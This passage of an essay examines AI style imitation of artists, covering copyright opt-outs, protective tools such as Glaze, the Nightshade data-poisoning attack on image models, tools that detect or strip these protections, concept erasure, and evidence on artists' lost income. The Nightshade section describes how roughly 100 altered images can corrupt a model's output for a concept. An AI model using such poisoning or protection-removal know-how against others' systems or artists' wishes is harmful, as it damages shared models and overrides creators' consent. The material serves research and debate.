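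The government has not chosen a replacement. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it was still considering the question and would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes would work. It had not published its promised review by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, the chair of a Commons committee, asked in a letter when the review would appear and which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

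British law still has no general exception for commercial training, so a developer who trains in Britain generally needs a licence. This is stricter than the EU rule, but a developer can avoid it by training abroad, the problem that led Getty to abandon its training claim. Australia is considering an opt-out plan much like the one Britain dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

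### The argument over opt-in

Under an opt-in system, developers would need permission before training on a work. Developers object mainly to the cost. At ten cents per picture, licensing a data set the size of LAION-5B would cost $585 million. Finding the owners might cost more than paying them, because many pictures online have no reliable credit.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that an opt-out spares developers from licensing every item while leaving rights holders some control. He adds that countries with strict rules may end up without models that reflect their culture. He accepts that an opt-out works only if reservations of rights are clear, standardised and machine-readable, and that any rule takes something from one side to give to the other.

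Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so restricting training is not the only way to protect creators. This is reasonable for a novelist worried about copied chapters, but it doesn't help an illustrator who objects to imitation, because copyright rarely covers style. Training is one of the few stages where copyright gives her any control over a model that imitates her.

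The cost argument is also weaker than it appears. Developers can license pictures in bulk from agencies, and Adobe trained Firefly on licensed pictures. Developers can still build a model from a licensed collection, though the collection will be smaller and the model may be less versatile. OpenAI moved towards opt-in for copyrighted characters in its Sora 2 video generator.

The stronger objection to an opt-out is that it puts the work on artists. A developer can write software once to check for permission, while hundreds of thousands of artists each have to learn about robots.txt, find a host that lets them use it and watch for new crawlers. The Squarespace figures suggest that most artists won't opt out, even when they strongly dislike AI training and need only click a button. If the law treats their silence as permission, developers will be able to train on most of these artists' work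 against their wishes.

### Fine-tuning and uploaded pictures

Even a perfect opt-out from a developer's training data would leave other ways to imitate an artist. The model based on Hollie Mengert's work was trained on 32 pictures, which anyone could save by hand in a few minutes. Robots.txt doesn't affect a person saving images through a browser, and an opt-out registry can't stop that person from training a model on the saved files on their own computer.

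In the EU, someone who fine-tunes a model on pictures with a valid reservation can't rely on Article 4 and may need another exception or the artist's permission. But to enforce a reservation, Mengert would have to find out who made the model, and others could keep sharing copies after she did.

An opt-out from training doesn't cover a user uploading an illustrator's picture to ChatGPT as an example, because the model uses the picture only for that request and its weights don't change. A service could compare uploads with a registry of protected pictures, but it would miss any picture the artist had not registered, and it would have to let artists upload their own work.

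Opt-outs also generally fail to cover other people's imitations. Rutkowski did not make the generated pictures that users post under his name, so he generally cannot reserve copyright in them. A developer who trains on those pictures and their captions could still teach the next model to associate his name with misty castles and dragons.

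## Technical defences against style mimicry

An opt-out can't stop someone from saving an artist's pictures by hand and training a model on them. Technical defences are meant to make those pictures, or the model itself, less useful to an imitator. Before publishing a picture, an artist can add protective perturbations, which are slight changes to its pixels intended to make a model trained on it learn the wrong style. A developer can use concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style.

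Most protective perturbations are meant to hinder someone who fine-tunes a model on a few of an artist's pictures. Concept erasure is for artists whose style the model can already imitate. Unlike a blocklist of names, it changes the model itself.

### How Glaze changes a picture

The best-known perturbation tool is Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released as free software in March 2023. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe developing it with professional artists, including Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI. The method has four steps:

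1. Glaze picks a target style unlike the artist's own. The researchers used 1,119 candidates and chose at random from those that were fairly far from the artist's work, but not the farthest.
2. An image model repaints a copy of the picture in the target style, keeping the subject and layout.
3. Glaze calculates small changes to the original's pixels, called a cloak. To an image model's encoder, the cloaked picture resembles the repainted copy.
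4. The artist publishes the cloaked original.

The third step is an optimisation problem. If x is the picture, δ the cloak, x′ the repainted copy and F(x) the encoder's numbers for a picture, Glaze looks for the cloak that does this:

minimise over δ: distance between F(x + δ) and F(x′)

subject to: visible change caused by δ < p

The limit p keeps the picture looking nearly the same to people. Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers, one for rough brushwork and one for strong colour. A soft charcoal portrait might be at (1, 1) and a copy repainted in the style of Van Gogh at (9, 9). A cloak within the limit might move the portrait to (5, 5). A model fine-tuned on many portraits cloaked this way would learn a blend of the two styles, and someone who asked for the charcoal artist's style would get pictures that don't look like the artist's work.

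The repainted copy shares the original's subject and layout, so the two differ mostly in style, and the cloak uses the small changes it is allowed on those differences. Older tools for hiding faces from recognition software changed everything about a picture at once, and Shan and colleagues found them too weak to prevent style mimicry.

Cloaking one picture took an average of 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor and 1.2 minutes on a graphics card. An illustrator with 300 pictures would need about 36 hours on the processor or 6 hours on the graphics card. The team later added a free web service for artists without powerful computers.

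### The 2023 survey and success rates

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists reached through professional networks. Nearly all (97%) expected AI mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure. Of those who posted work online, 53% had started posting less or taken work down, or expected to. More than 92% were willing to post pictures with the standard cloak, and about a third would have accepted a limit on changes to the picture four times as high, at which the changes are plainly visible.

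To test the protection, the team fine-tuned models on cloaked and uncloaked pictures and asked artists to rate the results. For four working artists, 4.6% of raters said mimicry had failed when the pictures were uncloaked. When the pictures were cloaked with Glaze, 94.3% rated the protection successful, and 87.2% did when only a quarter of the training pictures were cloaked.

These figures come from the tool's developers, and the raters belonged to a community that wanted it to work. Raters could count the protection as successful just because the generated picture was bad. That makes sense for artists, since a client won't buy a bad picture, but the result then depends on how well the researchers fine-tuned the model. Someone with a better set-up might get better pictures from the same cloaked files.

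The result for partly cloaked collections also assumes that the imitator trains on a mixture of cloaked and uncloaked pictures. An illustrator who cloaks the 300 pictures on her own site can't cloak 700 copies elsewhere, and an imitator could use only those copies, since fine-tuning can work with about 20 pictures. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that established artists remain exposed through older work. According to the Glaze website, the tool also has little or no effect on styles that models such as Stable Diffusion XL have already learned, like Van Gogh's. Glaze probably offers more to an obscure illustrator starting a portfolio than to an established artist like Greg Rutkowski.

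### Nightshade and the cost of ignoring an opt-out

The same laboratory's second tool, Nightshade, is meant to damage the original model for everyone who uses it. An artist might alter a picture of a dog so that an encoder represents it as a cat, but keep the caption "dog". If a developer trains a model on enough of these pictures, people who ask it for a dog get a cat. The optimisation has the same form as Glaze's, but its target is a generated picture of the wrong subject or style.

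Even when a model is trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, an attacker has to outweigh only those related to the chosen concept. Any one subject accounts for a small share of the total. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) examined 600 million captioned pictures and found the word "fantasy" in the captions of 0.04% of them, or about 240,000.

In the team's main tests, about 100 altered pictures were enough to make 85% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for the targeted prompt show the wrong thing, according to an automatic classifier. With 200, the figure was 96%. Simply attaching wrong captions took 500 to 1,000 pictures and was easier to detect.

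The figure of 100 comes from tests in which the researchers updated finished models with 100,000 new pictures, so the altered ones made up about one in a thousand. When they trained a model from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of unaltered pictures related to the concept, averaging 2% of them. If that proportion held for the 240,000 "fantasy" pictures, an attack would take about 4,800. A large group of artists could supply that many, but they would have to agree on a target and get the pictures into the training data.

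Nightshade also affects related prompts. When the team targeted "fantasy art", prompts for dragons and for the fantasy painter Michael Whelan also produced wrong images, while prompts for Van Gogh's style did not. This makes the attack harder to avoid by rewording a prompt, and it means one group's decision can change how a model handles another artist's name, whether or not that artist wants it to.

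Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent to developers who ignore robots.txt. Ignoring it otherwise has few consequences, but a developer who collects altered pictures risks spoiling an expensive model. In another test, the team targeted 250 concepts with 100 altered pictures each, which also badly damaged output for unrelated prompts. With 500 or more concepts, the output looked like random noise. Even 250 concepts required 25,000 altered pictures, a quarter of the number of unaltered pictures in the team's usual update, so the attack would be hard to repeat against a large company.

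### Independent tests of the protections

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, first unaltered and then after each of four countermeasures.

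Five paid raters compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work, judging which looked better and which matched the artist's style more closely. Raters would choose each picture about half the time if protection had no effect, and would almost never choose the one from the model trained on protected work if it worked perfectly.

With the most effective countermeasure, raters chose the picture based on protected work more than 40% of the time for the median artist, regardless of the protection tool. Results were similar for contemporary and historical artists. Even without a countermeasure, raters preferred the picture based on Glazed work about 30% of the time, whereas the researchers calculated that the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in how the two teams fine-tuned the model, which artists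 cannot control.

The study is good evidence that the 2023 success rates don't hold against someone determined to get round the tool, despite its limitations. It was small, and its raters were mostly not artists, because most of the artists the team approached did not want to help expose the tools' weaknesses. But potential customers are mostly not artists either. Its strongest claim, that an imitator who tries all four countermeasures does as well as with unprotected pictures, rests on comparing the best of four attempts with a single one, but an imitator can make four attempts too.

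Protection also varied a lot between artists. It seemed strongest for those who needed it least, whose styles the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. The tools gave artists no way to check how well their own work was protected.

Nightshade has since become easier to detect. Its developers had tested several filters that a company might use, and the better ones found 47% of the altered pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones. On a data set the size of LAION-5B, that would discard 585 million good pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures in tests and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered ones. The method also works on other tools, including Glaze.

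LightShed can detect pictures altered with Nightshade and also restore them so that a model can train on them normally. If it could only detect them, a developer who threw them out would be doing what the artists wanted. Restoration leaves the developer with less reason to exclude them. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reported that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total. The researchers said they wanted to warn those users and encourage better tools.

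*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that newer, widely available models can defeat current protections, and predicts that the threat will grow as those models improve.

### Is weak protection better than none?

The Glaze team has responded to attacks by testing them and updating the software. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported limitations in IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze's protection. Hönig and colleagues later found that the method's main idea was sound.

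The Glaze team replied to the Hönig study on its website, confirming that the most effective countermeasure greatly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It released version 2.1 in response. The team said the countermeasure often spoiled faces and textured work, but after receiving the researchers' code, it added that this code produced better pictures than its own first attempt to reproduce the method.

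The team disagreed with the study mainly about whether to offer imperfect tools at all. It compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and said artists understood that they would need to update it. It also overstated the study's position by reading it as an argument against releasing any tool that might later fail. The study argued that artists need much stronger evidence before they rely on such tools, and that researchers should look for other kinds of protection.

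Comparing Glaze to a spam filter makes it look better than it should. A spam filter only has to stop future messages, so an update makes up for most of its past failures, whereas a cloak has to keep working on every copy of a picture that anyone has already saved. Still, many would-be imitators won't bother with countermeasures, and even a small obstacle may put some of them off.

Whether Glaze leaves artists better off depends on what they would do without it. An illustrator who would post her portfolio anyway loses only some time and a little picture quality. One who had planned to keep her work offline, as many in the 2023 survey did, may post it because she trusts Glaze. If the protection fails, imitators get pictures they would not otherwise have had.

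### Newer protective tools

Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that respond more to an artist's name than to the subject of the prompt. They aimed their perturbations at four of these parts. They tested the method on 30 artists, with three to five pictures each, and used the CSD style encoder to compare the imitations with the originals.

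A lower score means a weaker resemblance. Imitations made from unprotected pictures scored 0.28, while those made from pictures protected by StyleProtect scored 0.23 and those protected by Mist scored 0.24. Glaze scored 0.36, which would mean that it made imitation easier, and three of the other four rival tools also did worse than no protection. More likely, the score is unreliable with so few pictures, in which case StyleProtect's 0.05 advantage doesn't show much either. The result was clearer on a small set of animation frames, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.25.

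StyleProtect changed the pictures over four times as much as Glaze did on a standard measure of visible difference. An artist might accept that for a small online preview but not for a portfolio piece. The researchers tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the method may work less well on newer models.

Protection varies between artists, and other researchers are working on this problem. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) covers predicting how well a perturbation will protect a particular picture and adjusting the perturbation to suit. A reliable prediction would at least let artists decide which pictures to keep offline.

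### Removing a style from a trained model

To remove Alphonse Mucha's style, a developer can change the model's weights so that his name has no more effect than a neutral prompt. At each step of generating an image, the program exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to the model's predictions. If "Mucha" no longer makes a difference, there is nothing to exaggerate. Unlike a blocklist, this can also work when the name reaches the model by a route the list doesn't cover.

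Erasing Alphonse Mucha's style from an image model is difficult because the model uses the same weights to produce his outlines and other artists'. Weak erasure leaves some of his style in the pictures, but stronger erasure may also make the model worse at generating Art Nouveau posters in other artists' styles. Developers usually try to limit this damage by choosing related subjects and styles for the model to preserve.

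Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) found in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that styles are harder to erase from a model than objects or famous faces. They took models from which a concept had been erased and copied the changes into the original model one component at a time, to see which of 16 components mattered. A single component accounted on average for 72% of the effect for a celebrity's face, 26% for an object and 21% for an artist's style, so removing a style means changing more of the model.

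For each concept they erased, they also measured the damage to 24 others, of which eight were near, eight middling and eight distant. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would suffer a third of it. When they erased a style, near concepts suffered 34.5% of the damage and distant ones 32.5%, compared with 39.4% and 29.4% when they erased an object. So a developer who erased Mucha and protected only other Art Nouveau artists would miss much of the damage. These figures are shares of the total, so they don't show that erasing a style does more damage overall than erasing an object.

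The paper's alternative, CAPE, leaves the model's numbers alone and weakens the style while the model is making a picture. To find what belongs to the style, it compares three prompts, for example:

- a harbour in Mucha's style
- a dog in Mucha's style
- a harbour in Monet's style

Features that the first two share are probably Mucha's style, and features that the first and third share are probably the harbour. CAPE looks for directions in the model's internal numbers that are strong in the first comparison and weak in the second. During generation it then makes this change to some of those numbers:

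new value = old value − strength × the part of it that lies along the style directions

The strength ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and is higher where the style is more obvious, such as in the swirling sky of a Van Gogh imitation.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists' styles, using three prompts per artist and five pictures per prompt. The table shows results for CAPE and two of the strongest alternatives, MACE and ESD-x. Higher numbers are better in every column.

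| Method | Change in texture | Distance from the style | Change in CSD style features | Fall in CLIP style score | Objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
| ESD-x | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |

CAPE ranked first of the eight on two of the four measures of style removal and third on the other two, including CSD. It also did best at keeping objects recognisable, narrowly ahead of MACE. Human ratings would be more convincing, because several of these scores rise whenever a picture changes a lot, for whatever reason, and Hönig and colleagues had rejected automatic scores as unreliable for judging mimicry.

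CAPE's main advantage is that it acts only when someone requests the protected style, so it should not affect a prompt for an ordinary Art Nouveau poster. Preparing it for one artist took only about 81 seconds and did not slow image generation afterward. At that rate, preparing it for all 4,700 artists on Midjourney's list would take about 106 hours on one graphics card.

The researchers also show examples in which CAPE suppressed Van Gogh's style when the prompt described it without naming him. Deleting his name from prompts did not suppress the style in these cases. But the researchers knew in advance which style to look for. A service would first have to work out that a prompt about misty castles and warm light was aimed at Rutkowski, and if it assumed this too often, it would interfere with fantasy painting in general. CAPE is also likely to work less well on styles that depend on composition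 or distorted shapes. Saul Steinberg's view of New York, for example, owes much of its character to its perspective.

### What artists and developers can still change

An artist has to choose a cloak before publishing a picture, while anyone who saves the picture can wait for a better countermeasure. When a new version of Glaze comes out, she can replace the file on her own site, but copies on Pinterest, in web archives and on other people's computers keep the old cloak or have none. Hönig and colleagues therefore regard the artist's disadvantage as permanent, however much the tools improve.

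A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still block style imitation after release. If users find a way to get an illustrator's style out of ChatGPT, OpenAI can change the model or the software around it, and the change applies to everyone's next request. But the artist has to rely on the company to do this and to keep doing it, whereas artists can use Glaze without anyone's permission.

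Developers lose that control when they release a model for download. CAPE doesn't remove a style from the model's weights, so anyone running their own copy could leave CAPE out. Erasing the style before release is more durable because the downloaded model no longer produces it on request, but users could restore it by fine-tuning the model on about 20 of the artist's pictures. Erasing Rutkowski's style from a future version of Stable Diffusion also wouldn't change existing copies of version 1.5.

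## The harms of style imitation and whether a date rule tracks them

Refusing a name, cloaking a picture and erasing a style all have costs for artists, users or developers. Whether those costs are worth paying depends on what harm style imitation does, and to whom. Artists and their supporters complain of at least five harms, and each needs different evidence:

- Lost commissions, when a client uses a generated picture instead of hiring the artist. The best evidence would be a fall in orders or fees for artists whose style a model can imitate, compared with similar artists whose style it can't.
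- Lost licensing income for estates, when a dead artist's heirs sell fewer licences for prints, books and merchandise. The estates' accounts from before and after 2022 would show this.
- False attribution, when people believe that an artist made or approved a picture and the artist did not. Researchers could count miscredited pictures and test what viewers believe.
- Use without consent. This may be wrong even if nobody loses money, so surveys of artists' wishes are relevant but can't settle the matter.
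- Crowding and sameness, when generated pictures make human work harder to find or make pictures in general more alike. Studies of attention and variety across a whole market could detect either.

Most of the research concerns AI images in general rather than style imitation. An illustrator can lose a job to a generated picture that looks nothing like her work, and a rule about artists' names would not prevent that.

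### What artists report about their income

Surveys differ widely on how many artists have lost income to AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 54% thought generative AI had reduced their income, and 80% thought they were competing with it. In a Japanese survey of about 300 visual creators, 22% reported losing income, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. In another Japanese survey, about 12% reported losing income, with 2.7% losing more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

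Recruitment probably explains part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues found most respondents through the first author's social networks and told them the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), by contrast, places 41% of its respondents in a "pragmatic middle", and 86% of that group said AI had been positive for their work. Adobe sells AI tools, and most of that group used AI every week, whereas 85% of Jiang's respondents never used it.

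Losing work to AI also doesn't always mean earning less. In a survey by the Association of Photographers in Britain, 58% of about 600 respondents had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income had risen 10% in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Some may have found other clients or raised their prices. In a survey of illustrators in ZURB's *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common*, about 60% said AI had affected their work or income, but ZURB concedes that the survey can't separate AI's effect from that of a slow year.

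None of these figures covers only artists whose own style has been imitated. *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a 2026 survey form from the Association of Illustrators, lists style imitation as a concern separate from reduced fees and shorter deadlines. Its results could help, although illustrators who lose a client rarely learn what the client used instead.

### Markets before and after AI images arrived

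Studies of online markets avoid some of these problems because they record what people did. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. It used comic artists as a comparison group because comics need characters to look the same from panel to panel, which the generator did badly. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

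Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to sites where they sold their work cut theirs by 14.3%. Each illustration also received fewer bookmarks. Both effects were larger for franchises, such as Pokémon, that attracted more AI pictures, which suggests that competition mattered as well as discouragement.

Uploads and bookmarks matter to artists who find paying subscribers through the site, though they are not income. The study is weaker evidence about style imitation, because someone who draws Pokémon competes with every generated picture of Pokémon, whether or not it resembles their own work.

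Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image marketplace that began admitting labelled AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, the marketplace kept them out of many categories, including pictures with brand names, which gave the researchers a comparison group. In the categories that admitted AI images, the number of active contributors rose by 88%, but about 23% of the contributors who did not use AI left. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of non-AI pictures fell substantially.

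This is good evidence that buyers accept AI pictures in place of human ones. The marketplace charged the same for every picture, so AI contributors did not win by charging less. But its customers chose among finished pictures, which differs from commissioning an artist.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) found a more favourable result in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, a study of commissions on a Chinese platform after a leak made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce. They reported that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%, with established artists keeping most of the market. The three figures can't all describe the same average, because 121% more orders at 36% of the old price would bring in about 20% less revenue. Even if total revenue did rise, artists had to fill many more orders at much lower prices to earn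 it.

Broader labour data show little effect from the early models. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no clear change in image-related freelance jobs after the first public image model appeared. Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* found little evidence that American artists' earnings had fallen by 2023, and mixed evidence on employment. It measured how exposed each occupation was to language models, so it may have missed harm from image models. All the evidence predates the much better image generators of 2025 and 2026.

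### What the artist's name adds

Researchers could isolate the harm from style imitation by comparing artists whom a model can imitate by name with similar artists whom it can't. The imitation threshold makes this possible in principle, because modern artists with slightly more than about 210 pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data should be easier to imitate than artists with similar careers and slightly fewer pictures. Nobody appears to have compared the incomes of two such groups. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) reports that, by their own account, Greg Rutkowski and other artists saw interest in their commissioned work fall as models learned to imitate them.

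There is better evidence that an artist's name makes a generated picture more valuable. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, asked 200 people to choose between T-shirts with generated designs at different prices. Adding "in the style of Alphonse Mucha" to the prompt raised what the average person would pay by $7.52. Naming the photographer Ansel Adams added $3.44, and naming Frida Kahlo reduced it by $2.71, although the Kahlo estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a second experiment, 168 people chose wall art, and an artist's name added $4.67 on average.

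These were hypothetical purchases, and the effect of a name can be much smaller. When the team added popular artists' names at random to 50,000 ordinary prompts, a model trained on human preferences favoured the version with the name by only about 51 to 49. A higher price also doesn't prove that the artist lost anything. Mucha died in 1939, and few people who buy a $15 T-shirt would otherwise have commissioned a living illustrator.

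The closest measurement of individual imitation comes from writing rather than images, so it is only a comparison. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had several AI models and 28 writers from leading American writing programmes imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and sample passages, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each of 30 living authors' complete works, their preference reversed.

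| Estimated chance of choosing the fine-tuned model's passage | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a human writer. The $81 excludes the editing a book would need.

The study shows that readers can prefer a cheap machine imitation to a skilled human one, at least in short passages. It doesn't show that they would choose the model over the author, because the human passages were imitations too. For expert readers, most of the difference came from fine-tuning, which a ban on names in prompts doesn't stop. If the same is true of pictures, the most damaging imitations of an illustrator may come from models like the one a Reddit user trained on Hollie Mengert's work, rather than from ChatGPT.

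### Estates, false credits and sameness

None of the market studies separates estates from working artists, so estates' losses are unknown. An estate has no new commissions to lose, but it can lose a sale if a hotel decorates its rooms with generated pictures that look like Picasso's instead of licensed prints. It could also gain if imitations make people want the originals. In Wang's experiments, the effect of naming a dead artist ranged from $7.52 for Mucha to a negative figure for Kahlo, so there is no reason to expect every estate to fare the same.

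False attribution is easier to show, and the pictures wrongly credited to Rutkowski are an example. Goetze describes a more malicious case, in which far-right trolls edited Sarah Andersen's comics to add racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that she had not written them. The trolls did this without AI, but a model that imitates her drawing would let them make new comics instead of altering old ones.

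Geddes (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, adds that consumers have trouble finding authentic work by artists they like. Elsewhere Geddes separates two interests artists have in how others credit them. An artist may want to disown pictures they did not make, and may also want credit for work that a developer used in training. A label reading "not by Greg Rutkowski" would serve only the first interest.

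The evidence that AI images crowd out artists is stronger than the evidence that they make art more alike. Pixiv illustrators lost attention as AI pictures arrived, but variety on the stock-image marketplace rose by 28% to 35%, depending on how Goldberg and Lam measured it. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) found that the average novelty of subject matter fell over time, while the most novel works became even more novel. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 2.6 million prompts and concluded, partly from the researchers' own judgment of the pictures, that most users seemed to want "more of the same".

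Blocking artists' names could make the sameness of AI images worse. If thousands of users ask for the style of Rutkowski, Craig Mullins or Ruan Jia, and ChatGPT replaces each name with much the same description of digital fantasy art, the pictures will probably be more alike than if it used the names.

### The argument that AI art is theft

Artists who object to image models often call them theft. Bonner (2026) reports in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI* that the artist Molly Crabapple has called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner replies that theft is a legal term and that any discussion has to begin with its meaning. Goetze, a philosopher who defends the accusation, concedes that it is literally false, since no artist has lost an original.

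Goetze also doubts that style theft can support the whole case. He treats it as a kind of plagiarism, taking credit for a style another artist developed. But artists learn by imitating people they admire, and it is hard to separate inspiration from copying a style. He thinks the argument shows, at most, that some users behave badly.

His main argument draws on the 17th-century philosopher John Locke and starts from the premise that people own their labour. An artist who makes a picture mixes that labour with ideas and techniques that are free for everyone, and so has a claim to the result. A developer who builds a model from the picture without permission is like a thief who bakes a cake from a farmer's stolen grain, because both did some work but had no right to the material they used.

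One objection is that every artist learns from other people's pictures without asking, so if training a model on them is theft, training a painter on them seems to be theft too. Goetze answers that artists share their work under a common understanding that other artists will learn from it, but they never agreed to its mass use in building commercial models. Similarly, people who tell their friends about a holiday on Facebook have not agreed to let advertisers use the information. He adds that image models threaten the livelihoods of people who already earn little, while the gains go to large companies.

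The point about consent is persuasive. Artists who post pictures today know that developers may train on them, but that does not mean they agree to it. Some people also change their behaviour when they learn of the practice. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that Unsplash photographers whose pictures were in an AI training set went on to upload about 40% fewer new ones than comparable users. The researchers did not ask the photographers why.

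Lost livelihoods are a weaker basis for calling AI art theft. An artist could lose just as many commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures, none of them the artist's own, and nobody would have stolen anything. The argument is about who should gain from automation.

Even if Goetze is right about training, a rule about names doesn't undo the wrong. A developer that trained on Rutkowski's pictures without permission and then refuses his name has still used his labour. Goetze also counts public domain works among the materials anyone may freely build on, so his argument gives no reason to protect Mucha or Monet, whose copyrights have expired in most of Europe.

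### Whether anyone can harm the dead

A date rule mostly protects dead artists, so it matters whether a dead artist can be harmed. George Pitcher argued in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that an event after death can harm the living person someone once was, by defeating something they cared about. He accepted that the dead person as they are now is dust and beyond harm. Joel Feinberg took a similar view in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined harm as a setback to someone's interests. By that definition, a neighbour who ruins your reputation in a town you never visit harms you even if you never find out.

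It is hard to explain how an imitation could harm a dead artist, because a fake Picasso sold in 2026 can't cause anything in 1973, the year Picasso died. Pitcher replied that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing a change in it. His example was that if the world were destroyed under the president after Ronald Reagan, Reagan would have been the second-to-last president throughout his own term, although nobody could have known it then. In the same way, if a painter who cared about never appearing in advertisements appears in one after death, it was already true during the painter's life that this wish would fail.

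Critics of the idea that the dead can be harmed draw on Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist when it comes. In "On Harming the Dead" (1987), Joan Callahan argued that people's sense of having wronged the dead has other explanations. On that view, a misleading imitation of Picasso's work may wrong his family, his admirers or its buyer, but not Picasso himself.

Neither side's argument leads to a cut-off at 1912. If Pitcher is right, the harm depends on what the artist wanted. Mucha might have welcomed some imitation, since he published a pattern book, *Documents décoratifs*, in 1902 so that other artists and craftspeople could use his designs. Van Gogh may have cared about his reputation as much as Kahlo did about hers, and the date of his last painting doesn't change that. If the critics are right, only living people's interests count. A family's grief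 is a good reason to wait some years before imitating the artist's work, but the wait should start at the artist's death, not at the last painting.

### Testing the date rules against the harms

The table covers the five harms for four groups of artists, assuming copyright lasts for the artist's life plus 70 years. The last three rows show how OpenAI's rules, as written, treat each group.

| | Living artists | Dead, still in copyright | Dead, out of copyright, active after 1912 | Earlier artists |
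|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rutkowski | Picasso | Mucha | Van Gogh |
| Lost commissions | Likely for some; size unknown | None | None | None |
| Lost licensing income | Possible | Possible; no figures | Little | Little |
| False attribution | Well documented | Misleads buyers; may hurt the estate | Misleads buyers | Misleads buyers |
| Use without consent | Yes, unless the artist agreed | Disputed; heirs can object | Disputed | Disputed |
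| Crowding and sameness | Loss of attention; mixed evidence on variety | Indirect, through living artists | Indirect, through living artists | Indirect, through living artists |
| Living-artist rule, March 2025 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 100-year rule, October 2023 | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced if active in the last 100 years | Allowed |
| 1912 rule, February 2024 | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |

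All three rules depend on who the artist is and ignore what the user does with the picture. Each rule therefore either blocks or permits all imitation of a given group of artists, whichever of the five harms is at issue. The 1912 rule blocks both a Mucha-style birthday card and a forged Picasso, while the living-artist rule permits both.

"Indirect" in the table means the harm falls on someone the user never named. A café that generates a Mucha-style poster might otherwise have hired a living illustrator who works in Art Nouveau. The 1912 rule doesn't help that illustrator, since ChatGPT would replace Mucha's name with "Art Nouveau" and still make the poster.

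Date rules are easier to apply than a living-artist rule. A chatbot has to apply its rule in seconds, often to an artist it knows little about. Almost any illustrator working today obviously made their latest picture after 1912. It is harder to establish whether an obscure illustrator born in 1940 is still alive, and the model's training data may not include a recent death. Under the living-artist rule, wrongly guessing that the illustrator is dead could expose a living person to imitation, whereas a date rule would protect the illustrator either way.

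Under the living-artist rule, protection ends the day the artist dies, when the family may be least able to deal with many imitations. A date rule instead protects the estate for as long as it can license the work.

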